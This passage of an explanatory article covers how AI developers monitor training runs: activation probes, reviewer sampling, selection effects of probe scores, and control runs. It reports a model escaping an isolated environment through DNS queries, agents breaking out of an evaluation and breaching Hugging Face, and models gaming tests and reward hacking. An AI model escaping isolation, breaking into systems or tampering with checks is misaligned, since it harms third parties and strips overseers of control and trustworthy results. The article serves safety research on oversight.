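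OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. It can use this sample to estimate how often the probes miss common failures. If the reviewer finds three missed cases in the sample, there are probably about 60 in all the unflagged activity. Rare failures are harder to find this way. If the probes miss ten cases, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on the same system, says the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

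But OpenAI sends reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, and internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, straight to the reviewer without using the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. The system therefore does not use internal signals to screen the training runs where a developer might most want an early warning.

OpenAI tracks misalignment flags during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Since it doesn't use the probes in these runs, the flags presumably come from the reviewer. This monitoring resembles the checkpoint routine, but uses the model's written reasoning and actions as the signal instead of its activations.

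Diario TI reports that during a training run in September 2026, a model used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. If training runs already bypassed the probes at that time, activations played no part in the detection.

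OpenAI also replayed an incident from July, in which its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The misalignment monitors had not been running during that evaluation. In the replay, the current system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay is a useful check on a known incident, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new one, because OpenAI had expanded the system after learning what had happened.

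Activation monitoring may become more important if written reasoning becomes less informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models and that it was investigating alternatives, including activation-based methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

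Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) argues for using probes to monitor training runs. The company ran three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. It computed a direction for cheating as a difference of means from simple synthetic coding examples. The direction also responded to ordinary web text about gaming a measure, such as a passage about computers designed to do well only on speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that a language model missed when checking the written reasoning.

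Goodfire suggests that developers could pause runs when the probes detect cheating, or fix tasks that are impossible to solve honestly. Fixing tasks is attractive because it removes a reason to cheat without adding the probe to the reward. But Goodfire was still researching whether these actions reduce cheating.

### Selection and control runs

A probe can still influence which model training produces, even if it is kept out of the loss and reward. If developers discard every run with a high reading, or release the checkpoint with the lowest one, they are selecting for low readings. Some of the selected models may behave better, while others may only behave badly in ways the probe is less able to detect.

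Choosing a checkpoint by its probe score can also mislead developers through chance alone. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally flattering and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The lowest score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, even though that checkpoint is no better than the rest. Developers therefore need to check their choice with a measure they didn't use to make it.

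A rising score in a single run also doesn't show whether the data, the reward, longer responses or further training caused the rise. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, both trained by reinforcement learning on the same kind of programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that failed to notice tampering with the tests, and the other had a stricter grader. The copy with the weak grader eventually cheated about 80% of the time, while the other hardly ever tried. Confident answers to questions that required missing tools became more common in the first copy and less common in the second. The weak grader, rather than reinforcement learning on programming in general, therefore probably caused the increase.

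The September incident has no such comparison. It shows that OpenAI detected an escape and stopped to strengthen its defences, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if training had continued, or how many other incidents the monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards that block an action also limit what it can learn about how the model would have behaved without them.

Developers can rarely afford to repeat a large run in full. They can instead start from the last checkpoint before the score rose and train two short continuations, one unchanged and one without the suspected data or reward. If the score rises only in the unchanged continuation, and behavioural tests show the same difference, that is good evidence that the suspected data or reward caused the rise. A negative result is harder to interpret because a slow effect might not appear in a short continuation.
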